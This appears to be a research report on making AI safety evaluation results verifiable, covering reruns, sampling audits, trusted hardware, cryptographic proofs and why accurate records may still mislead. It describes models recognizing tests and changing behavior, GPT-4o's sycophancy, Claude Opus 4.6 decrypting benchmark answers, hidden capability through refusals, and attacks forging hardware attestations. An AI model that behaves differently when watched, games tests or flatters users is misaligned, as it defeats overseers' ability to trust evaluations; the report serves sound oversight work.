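A setting called "deterministic" may not be enough to make results repeatable. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. They compared the models' raw token scores while varying the batch and other details of how the programs handled each request. Three of the four configurations matched every time on a Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test on a Gemma model. Qin and colleagues then built their own system, which they proved mathematically to be repeatable under stated assumptions, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It runs on one GPU at a time and doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues got identical results on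 three types of NVIDIA GPU for the layers that do most of the arithmetic.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against all deterministic inference, on the grounds that the variation in a model's answers is informative. This is a fair objection to testing at temperature 0. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, so the setting changed the result as well as the randomness. A model that complies with a request one time in ten may refuse it every time at temperature 0. The lab can keep temperature 1.0 and make its runs repeatable by recording the seed, the number that determines the random draws. Running each request with several seeds would also show the variation.

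### Three standards of agreement

The lab has to decide what counts as the same result before anyone reruns the test.

| Standard | What the person rerunning needs | What can get past |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | Weights, seeds, and the same software and type of GPU | A wrong mark on a genuine answer |
| Identical item scores | Requests, settings, grader and the mark for each request | A rewritten answer that earns the same mark |
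| Totals within a tolerance | Requests, settings, grader and the total | A few altered marks |

A verifier can come close to the first standard without perfectly repeatable software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the verifier feeds the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks, at each token, whether the same seed would have led to the same choice. Since the copy always continues from the recorded text, one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. On honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match. The verifier measures how far off the others are and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly identifies a model quantized to 4 bits. It is also faster than generating the answer again, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

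Requiring identical item scores suits the lab's rule well, because the rule's count is a sum of marks. But many honest agent evaluations would fail this requirement. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent attempted each task five times. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its result varied between attempts on about 37% of tasks.

An overall score can stay steady across runs while individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times. The agent's overall score, out of 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94, yet 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall score is good enough for ranking agents, but it can't confirm the recorded result of any single scenario.

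The size of the tolerance also matters. If the lab tested a model with a true failure rate of 2.4% on two fresh sets of 500 requests, the counts could easily differ by nine. But with a tolerance of nine, a rerun that found 20 failures would confirm a record of 12, even though the recorded result was under the 3% limit and the rerun was over it. The counts should vary less when the lab reruns the same 500 requests. The lab should run the evaluation several times in advance, measure how much the count varies and set the tolerance from that. It should also require both results to fall on the same side of the 3% limit.

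### Rerunning 60 of the 500 requests

Rerunning a random sample takes less work than repeating the whole test. Suppose the model complied with 20 of the 500 requests, or 4%, and someone changed eight of those answers to refusals, so that the record shows only 12. Assume for now that the model gives the same answer every time a request is rerun, so rerunning the sample will reveal any altered answers in it.

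An auditor picks 60 requests at random, leaving 440 unchecked. The first altered item is among the unchecked ones with probability 440/500. If it is, the second is too with probability 439/499, and so on. The chance of missing all eight is:

```
440/500 × 439/499 × ... × 433/493 ≈ 0.36
```

The auditor therefore has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to rerun about 156 requests, nearly a third of the test.

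The cheat could also have changed only six answers, since 14 failures would pass, and a sample of 60 would include at least one of the six only 54% of the time. If the model had 15 failures, changing one answer would be enough. A sample of 60 has a 12% chance of including that answer, and the auditor would need to sample 475 requests for a 95% chance. Small samples are good at exposing a log that someone invented entirely, but they can easily miss a few changed answers. A team is most tempted to make such changes when a few answers decide the result.

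The stricter limit based on a confidence bound makes cheating harder. It allows at most 7 failures in 500, so someone would have to hide 13 of the 20 failures, and the auditor's sample of 60 requests would include at least one of those 13 81% of the time. The auditor can also choose some requests deliberately. If similar models mostly fail on the 40 requests about poisons, the auditor should rerun all 40 and add a random sample of the rest. But for a test as short as the lab's, it makes more sense to rerun everything.

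If reruns don't reproduce the original results exactly, a single mismatch is weak evidence that the record is false. If 1% of items change by chance, an honest record will show at least one mismatch in a sample of 156 about 79% of the time. The direction of the changes is more useful. Between two honest runs, changes from refusal to compliance should be about as common as the reverse, whereas hidden failures add only changes from refusal to compliance. If a full rerun turned ten refusals into compliance and only two compliant answers into refusals, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 2% of the time. The same comparison can expose a team that submitted the luckiest of several runs.

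### Published scores that others reran

Epoch AI, a research group, tested one model from each of eight leading developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared the results with the developers' published scores. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, which had a published score of 69.8% and an Epoch score of 67%. None of the gaps was statistically significant. These results suggest that the developers did not greatly exaggerate their scores, but the test has only 198 questions, so a developer could have added about four points without failing Epoch's significance test.

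Other reruns have differed far more. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 10% in Epoch's 2025 test on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after the company had claimed 25%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, with 32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch. These gaps don't show that anyone invented a score. OpenAI had let o3-mini use a programming tool, while Epoch used its own agent software, and OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed. A binding check would have caught a clearer failure by Meta, which, according to BusinessGhana, admitted to promoting scores from a different version of a model than the one it released to developers.

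Missing details can make an honestly reported score impossible to reproduce. *MTEB* is a public ranking of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) reports that its maintainers replaced developers' own scores with verified ones. Some models needed a short prefix before each piece of text, and the maintainers could reproduce one model family's published scores only after adding support for these prefixes. Epoch AI found that scores for every open model it tested also varied with the company hosting the model, sometimes because the host returned errors or cut answers short. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis found similar variation for one OpenAI model, even after averaging 32 runs per host.

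Organizations rarely publish repeats of each other's evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test combinations. Among the results checked for basic settings, such as temperature, 96.5% were missing at least one setting. Several organizations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for.

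A rerun can also confirm a misleading score. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, found that in 63% of its successful solutions on a programming test, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell even further. Repeating the test under the original conditions would probably have given about 87% again.

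### When the rerun disagrees

If the record shows 12 failures and the rerun produces 20, the gate should hold the release rather than accept whichever result passes. It should keep both records and send them to someone outside the team that wants the release.

That person should first regrade the saved answers, which takes little time and doesn't require the model. Regrading can be easier to repeat exactly than a full rerun. For example, anyone can run the public scoring program from *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive writing, on its saved outputs and get exactly the published automatic scores, but the outputs can't be regenerated exactly because the researchers did not fully record the settings and software. If regrading changes the lab's count, the fault is in the grading. If the count stays at 12, the next step is to compare the two runs' prompts, dates, software, hosts and memory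 limits.

The reviewer can then rerun each disputed request ten times. A request that the model answers five times and refuses five times is borderline. If the model answers all ten times but the record shows a refusal, the person who signed the record has to explain the discrepancy.

The lab should decide in advance what happens if nobody finds the cause. It could use the worse result or the average. Here the average is 16 failures in 500, or 3.2%, so either rule would block the release. A third run to decide between the two results is acceptable only if the registered plan included one. If the reviewer finds a fault, the team should fix it and register a new final run. The team that wants to release then has to do the work, as with Debian's gate, which blocks a package until it can be reproduced.

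### Who reruns the test and what they need

A second team inside the lab can repeat an evaluation most easily, because it already has the weights, the GPUs and permission to handle requests about poisons. It can catch a broken grader or a faulty copy of the model, but it works for the same executives, who may badly want the release.

An outside evaluator has less reason to go along with a false result, especially if the lab neither chooses nor pays it. To repeat the evaluation, it needs the 500 requests, the system prompt, the settings, the seeds, the grader, and access to the model with the same filters on or off. Even then, its conditions may differ from the lab's. Anthropic points out that a developer can reserve machines for its own evaluations, while outsiders can't easily do so. A government institute could suit the most dangerous material, since it doesn't compete with the lab and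 may already have secure facilities. It would still need skilled staff and enough computing power to finish before the planned release.

Repeating an evaluation takes little compute for 500 short requests but a lot for agents. The 120 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, an average of more than 200 million per run of 500 tasks. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most advanced models has risen between threefold and eighteenfold a year. An evaluator who can't afford a full rerun could regrade every saved log, which is relatively cheap, and rerun a random sample of tasks. With the model's weights and the random seeds, the evaluator could also rerun the model using the tool responses recorded in a log, without rebuilding the environment.

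Many outside evaluators can only send requests to the lab's servers, so they see the model's answers but not its weights. The lab could run a more cautious model on those servers than the one it plans to release, and every repeated request would still return the same answer. To rule that out, the evaluator needs either the weights, so that it can compute their digest and run them, or proof from the server of which model is running.

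## Proving with trusted hardware which model was tested

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can show an outside evaluator which model is answering without exposing the weights. The chip isolates the TEE from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who run the machine.

### How a chip measures and signs code

When a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts, the hardware computes a digest, called the measurement, of the software loaded into it. The hardware then signs the measurement with a private key that ordinary software on the machine can't read. The chip's maker certifies the matching public key.

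The measurement covers only the software present at the start. A model's weights are usually loaded later, so the measured program has to compute their digest and add it to the statement before it is signed. The verifier can rely on that digest because the measurement identifies the program that computed it. A program that reported a false digest would have a different measurement.

The verifier has three things to check, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. The signature must trace back to the chip's maker, the measurement must be on a list that the verifier trusts, and the statement must contain a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that nobody can submit an old one. A release gate could apply these checks along with its usual ones:

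```
allow if there is a statement s with
    s.signature traces back to the chip's maker
    s.measurement is on the list of approved evaluation programs
    s.challenge == the random number sent for this run
    s.model == digest of the files to be released
    s.test == digest of the registered requests, settings and grader
    s.complied + s.refused == 500
    s.complied <= 7
```

The second check takes the most work, because a measurement doesn't show what the program does. Someone has to read the source code, build the program and confirm that the result has the same measurement. This works only if the build is reproducible, as it is for the packages that Debian's gate accepts.

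### Attestable Audits, step by step

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a way to run a safety test when the model's developer and the tester don't trust each other. Suppose a government institute wrote the 500 harmful requests and won't show them to the lab, and the lab won't show its weights to the institute. A hospital also wants to know that the model it uses is the one that passed.

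If the model is too big for the TEE that will run the test, the lab can first quantize it inside another TEE. This second TEE creates a new key pair and signs a statement containing its measurement and the public key. The lab checks the statement, then encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can read them. The TEE quantizes the model, encrypts the smaller copy and returns it. It also signs a statement containing the digests of both versions and publishes it in a public log.

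A new TEE publishes its own key in the same way. The lab then sends it the encrypted model, and the institute sends it the encrypted test code and requests. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps hostile code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the program. The test code outputs one overall result, such as 12 compliant answers in 500.

The TEE then publishes the result with a signed statement that ties it to the digests of the model and the test. The paper's description includes the result in the signed statement, but its pseudocode signs only the two digests and publishes the result separately. If someone implemented the pseudocode as written, the signature would still be valid if the published score were changed.

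In the last step, the TEE that will serve the model to the hospital downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own. When the lab loads a model, the TEE computes its digest and shuts down if it doesn't match. The hospital checks the TEE's statement and sends an encrypted prompt. It gets back an answer and a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result. If the answer is harmful, the hospital can show a regulator that it came from the model that passed.

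This prevents the lab from testing a cautious model and serving a different one, if the hospital's software checks the statements. It also prevents the lab from rehearsing privately on the same requests, because the institute takes part in every run.

One overall result isn't enough for the lab's gate, however, so the TEE should also sign a digest of the full log, and an approved reviewer could then read the log. The grader needs to run in a TEE too, because if the test code sends the answers to a grader on another company's servers, the signed statement doesn't show which grader marked them.

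### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, using CPUs only. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with its weights quantized to 4 bits. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice exam questions, news articles to summarize, and chat messages that include some jailbreak attempts. The researchers compared the enclave with two ordinary setups and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

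| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

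The enclave had little effect on the scores. The two 4-core setups gave similar results, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to random sampling. Accuracy on exam questions was higher on the GPU partly because the quantized model more often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Excluding those answers, the enclave's accuracy was 57.4%.

The paper understates the prototype's cost relative to a GPU. It lists the prototype as costing 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure is right, since $5.80 is 2.2 times $2.61. But the second comes from dividing $2.61, the price *without* the enclave, by the GPU's $0.12. Dividing the $5.80 price with the enclave by $0.12 gives about 48.

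Even at 48 times the GPU's cost, the enclave is not expensive for a model this small. If the answers averaged 300 tokens, the lab's 500 requests would cost about $9 in the enclave and 18 cents on the GPU. Time is a bigger problem, since the test would take about 23 hours instead of 12 minutes. Most of that delay comes from the lack of a GPU, because the enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. Memory was also a problem, and a leading lab's model would not have fit.

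### Confidential computing on GPUs

Newer hardware removes much of this cost. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the GPU signs a statement about itself and the hardware encrypts traffic between the GPU and the main processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on such GPUs might cost as little as 5 times as much as an ordinary run. Measurements from 2026 are far lower.

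*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares the speed of one H100, a GPU from 2022, with confidential mode on and off. With it on, two models produced 15% and 17% fewer tokens per second. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of only 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, including for a model with 229 billion parameters spread over four or eight GPUs. Standard software lost 30% to 40% in some setups, mainly because it made the GPU wait for encrypted transfers that could have run in the background. The loss also depended on the length of the answers. On eight GPUs, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048.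 The lab's model mostly writes short refusals, so its evaluation would probably lose closer to 14%, which is still easily acceptable for 500 requests.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured speed but didn't test whether the protection holds. They used a single machine, so their results don't cover models spread over several. Still, their results contradict *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which says running a large model entirely inside TEEs is impractical because of memory limits and slowness.

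Attestation adds little time to an evaluation already running inside a TEE. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system on an H100 that signs statements about evaluations, quantization and fine-tuning. For an exam-style benchmark held in memory, computing the digests and signing the result added between 0.9% and 2.5% to the run time. With Llama-3.1-8B, that was about 12 seconds on a run of nearly eight minutes. The overhead rose to as much as 11% when the program read the questions from disk and had to digest each one as it arrived.

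Few companies offer this, which is now the main obstacle. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that none of them let customers of their standard model services verify that a model runs in a TEE, and none signed the results of its evaluation tools. Ansari blames product decisions more than missing technology, since Amazon and Google already rent out the underlying hardware. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Microsoft, which Ansari did not review, has a service that publishes which model, software and system prompt versions it has approved.

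### When the lab owns the machine

A TEE protects well against someone who has broken into the machine's software, but much less well against someone who can open the case. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) described an attack called TEE.fail, which affects the TEEs of both Intel and AMD. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory. Such a key let them sign false statements. They ran AI programs with no protection and still passed Nvidia's check for confidential computing.

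Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what these products protect against, and Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the memory encryption in current processors. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company whose guards it trusts, but it is a poor fit for a release gate, where the lab under examination may own the building. Schnabl and colleagues claimed that their design resists physical attackers. TEE.fail undermines that claim for the Intel and AMD systems they suggest as alternatives, though it did not target the Amazon system they used.

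The lab can reduce the risk by running the evaluation in a data center whose owner has no stake in the release. Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers check where a machine is, or accept statements only from particular processors known to be in secure places. Another option is to repeat the test on TEEs from different makers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, because breaking any one TEE is enough to leak the weights or the requests.

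How much this matters depends on who is likely to cheat. A team trying to meet a deadline is unlikely to wire equipment into a server, and a TEE would stop the team from entering last month's figures. A government with a lot at stake might well tamper with the server. Even before TEE.fail, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

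### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets people rely on mathematics instead of trusting the hardware. The lab first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the output came from those weights and the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the run. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) lists cheats this would expose, such as secretly swapping in a cheaper model, quantizing the original without notice, or returning a stored answer.

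The verifier has to trust the software that checks the proof and assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. This is much safer than trusting everyone with access to a server. The verifier also needs to know that the published commitment matches the model that customers will get.

Proofs used to be too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. By November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) listed published systems that took between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token, plus milliseconds to seconds to check the proof. Figures in *Sable* (2026) work out to about 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than an earlier system, zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a faster GPU.

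At those speeds, proving 500 answers of 300 tokens would take between 50 minutes and 38 hours. Ansari rates such proofs as needing years more research. That makes sense for a service that must prove every answer it gives to millions of people, but a release evaluation needs a proof only once per model, and a lab can wait a day. A model ten times the size would take roughly ten times as long, however, and the fastest systems don't all protect the weights equally. *Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they could leak information about the weights. The paper mentions another system, FlashProve, that adds zero knowledge with similar overhead per active parameter on a much larger model.

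A proof may also concern a slightly different model, because many of these systems replace some of the model's calculations with approximations that are easier to prove. Wang measured almost no effect on how well the models predicted text, but even a tiny difference could change the lab's count, as rounding on GPUs can, so the lab should take its count from the answers it proved.

Spot checks take less computation than proving the whole calculation. The lab commits to every step, then proves only a random selection, which works only if the lab can't predict or influence the choice. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this layer by layer for models as large as Llama-2-70B, although it reports only one run at that size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, compared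 with 388 seconds for zkLLM's proof. In exchange for this speed, the scheme relies on weaker assumptions, and each proof reveals a few of the model's weights.

| Method | Extra work for the lab | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on a GPU | About 1% to 20% with suitable software | The chip makers, their keys and whoever guards the machine |
| Full proof | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times an ordinary run | Mathematical assumptions and the proof software |
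| Spot-check proof | Much less than a full proof | The same, plus a random choice that the lab can't influence |

For most labs, a TEE in someone else's data center is the practical choice today. Full proofs make more sense when the model is small enough and the lab's opponents would never trust a chip the lab could access.

### When the deployed system differs from the tested one

Scher and Thiergart suggest authenticating an evaluation by checking that the TEE uses the same code and weights during evaluation and deployment. Applied strictly, this would require a new evaluation after every software update. The lab needs to know which changes will alter its digests and which of those changes matter.

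| Change after the test | Does the weights' digest change? | Is a new evaluation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Yes | Yes, on the quantized files |
| Fine-tuning that alters the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning stored in a separate file | No | Yes |
| Same numbers saved in another file format | Yes | No, if a TEE signs the conversion |
| New system prompt | No | Yes, unless the test already covered it |
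| New tools or a higher temperature | No | Yes |
| Weaker filter | No | Only if the filter was on during the test |
| New serving software or type of GPU | No | A rerun of part of the test, then all of it if the results differ |

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, is the most dangerous change. It can disable a model's safety training, according to research that Ansari cites, and it doesn't always alter the original weights. A common method stores the changes in a small extra file called an adapter, which the server loads alongside the weights. A gate that checks only the original weights would miss the adapter, so Chantasantitam and colleagues' system computes a separate digest for it.

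The system prompt, filters, tools and settings also shape a model's answers. If the TEE's statement covers them as well as the weights, any change to them will show up as a mismatch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* does this for the prompt template and the scoring rules. But many customers write their own system prompts. The lab can't test them all, but it can test a range, including some that tell the model to be as helpful as possible.

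*Attestable Audits* allows a developer to test a quantized copy and deploy the full model, relying on a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. The lab should be stricter, because that statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues tested copies at 2, 4 and 8 bits and got 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers in 500. They suggest that quantization may have very little effect, but these counts are too small to rule out a moderate one, and similar totals could hide different failures. Now that GPUs can run large models in confidential mode, the lab can usually avoid the question by testing the version it will ship.

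Signed statements about quantization or fine-tuning are still useful for tracing a model's history. Chantasantitam and colleagues show how to chain them, so that a hospital could confirm that the model answering its prompts came from a particular base model, fine-tuned on a particular dataset. If someone later finds a fault in the base model, the hospital will know that its own model may be affected. The chain doesn't make the base model's test result valid for the fine-tuned model.

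### A signed run of a bad test

The strongest of these proofs shows that certain code ran on a certain model and gave a certain result. Suppose the test program ignores the model and always outputs "0 of 500". A TEE would still measure the program, run it and sign the result, and the signed statement would be accurate. A zero-knowledge proof of the same program would also be valid.

The gate's only defense is its list of approved measurements, so somebody competent has to read a program before adding its measurement to the list. Programs are usually opened to checking by publishing their code, but the test requests have to stay secret. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor and a regulator agree on the program and the requests before the test. The hospital therefore has to trust their judgment that the 500 requests are hard enough, because a chip's signature can't show that.

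## When an accurate evaluation record says little about safety

Suppose the lab's record has passed every check. The signatures are valid, the digests match, a TEE signed the result, and an outside evaluator reran the test and got the same count. The model complied with 7 of the 500 harmful requests, few enough to pass even the stricter rule. The hospital then knows how the model answered those 500 requests under those settings, but it still doesn't know whether the test measured the harm it is worried about, or whether the model will behave the same way with real users.

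### A harm that nobody tested for

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update got through the company's release process.

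The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Results looked good on broader tests of skills such as coding and chat, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

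The A/B test was a poor way to settle that disagreement. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval would probably do well on such a test whether or not it was good for people.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days mattered. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good, let volunteers try some models early,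 and publish known limitations even for small updates.

A sycophancy test can catch a repeat of this failure. The commitment on testers' impressions could do more, because a person can object to a harm before anyone has written a test for it. The lab's gate could require signed approval from several people who have used the model, and hold the release if any of them objects.

### Questions the model has already seen

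A test is contaminated if the model has already been exposed to its questions or answers, usually in training data. Prior exposure to a refusal test makes a model look safer than it is. Memorized answers to a test of dangerous knowledge make a model look more dangerous than it is, so a gate may block it unnecessarily.

Answers can also leak during the test. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the benchmark's answers have spread through papers, blog posts and GitHub pages, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. An accurate record would list those answers as correct, and a reviewer would need a log of the model's actions to see how it got them.

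One way to detect practiced answers is to include questions from a source that played no part in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company took half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. If a model resists the familiar attacks much better than the new ones, it has probably learned those attacks rather than general caution. The lab could likewise take 250 of its 500 requests from a source it had not used in training.

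### Tests that every model passes

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a clear example in its tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads through a tool, such as a web page. The scores show how well each model resisted:

| Model | "Connectors" test | "Search and Function-Calling" test |
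|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

On the first test, GPT-5.4 appeared about as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol, but on the second it failed more than three times as often. A gate that used only the first test would have provided no reason to prefer the newer model. By September 2026, recent models had saturated both tests and OpenAI had retired them.

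When models pass nearly all of a test, labs often replace it with questions that current models get wrong. OpenAI did this with its tests of disallowed content, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A model that complies with 10% of disallowed requests chosen for their difficulty may be safer than one that complies with 2% of blunt ones, so the lab would have to set a new limit for each new test.

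### One try and many tries

A high average can also hide unreliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. One weaker model scored only 18.6%.

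These figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception. The exam doesn't test refusals, where consistency matters even more because an attacker can keep asking and needs only one useful answer.

The lab's count of 7 in 500 could describe two different models. One always complies with the same seven requests and never with the others, so an attacker gains nothing by asking again. The other has a 1.4% chance of complying each time it gets any request, so an attacker who asks ten times succeeds about 13% of the time. To tell them apart, the lab has to send each request repeatedly. OpenAI uses a strict version of this in its tests of longer conversations, where a model given *n* attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe help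 in any of them.

### Abilities that the test did not bring out

Some release rules limit what a model can do, such as how much it can help someone make a biological weapon. Under such a rule, a low score counts in favor of release, but the model may have scored low only because the testers didn't try hard enough or because it declined to answer.

OpenAI has 60 unpublished questions about the hands-on knowledge such work requires, with a warning threshold of 80%. GPT-5.4 scored 65%, but it had refused some questions or answered them only partly. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 83.8%. The model's real knowledge lay somewhere between the two scores. A gate that used only the first score would have put the model well below the threshold, even though a jailbreak might have turned the refusals into answers.

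Reporting both figures is a good remedy because it takes no extra testing. Evaluators can also remove obstacles before the test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its biology filters off, along with a "railfree" version of the model. OpenAI still treats its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more capability.

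### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave well in a test because it suspects it is being tested. Evaluators look for signs of this suspicion in the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) or with tools that read its internal activity. OpenAI reports results from its own simulations and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

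| Model | What the evaluators examined | Share with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "max" reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated audit | 36% |
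| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated continuations of real coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated continuations of real coding tasks | 2.8% |
| Various models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

The Claude figures count only transcripts in which a judge model linked the recognition to a choice Claude made, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given so much recognition and only three days of testing.

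A model may also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

It is less clear how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this result very tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one test. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

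Other studies have found weaker or more complicated effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused more often when they suspected a test of either abilities or safety, but this is only a correlation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that the term "evaluation awareness" covers at least three weakly related traits, so a lab that reports "low evaluation awareness" should specify what it measured.

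Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect purposes moved the results in opposite directions.

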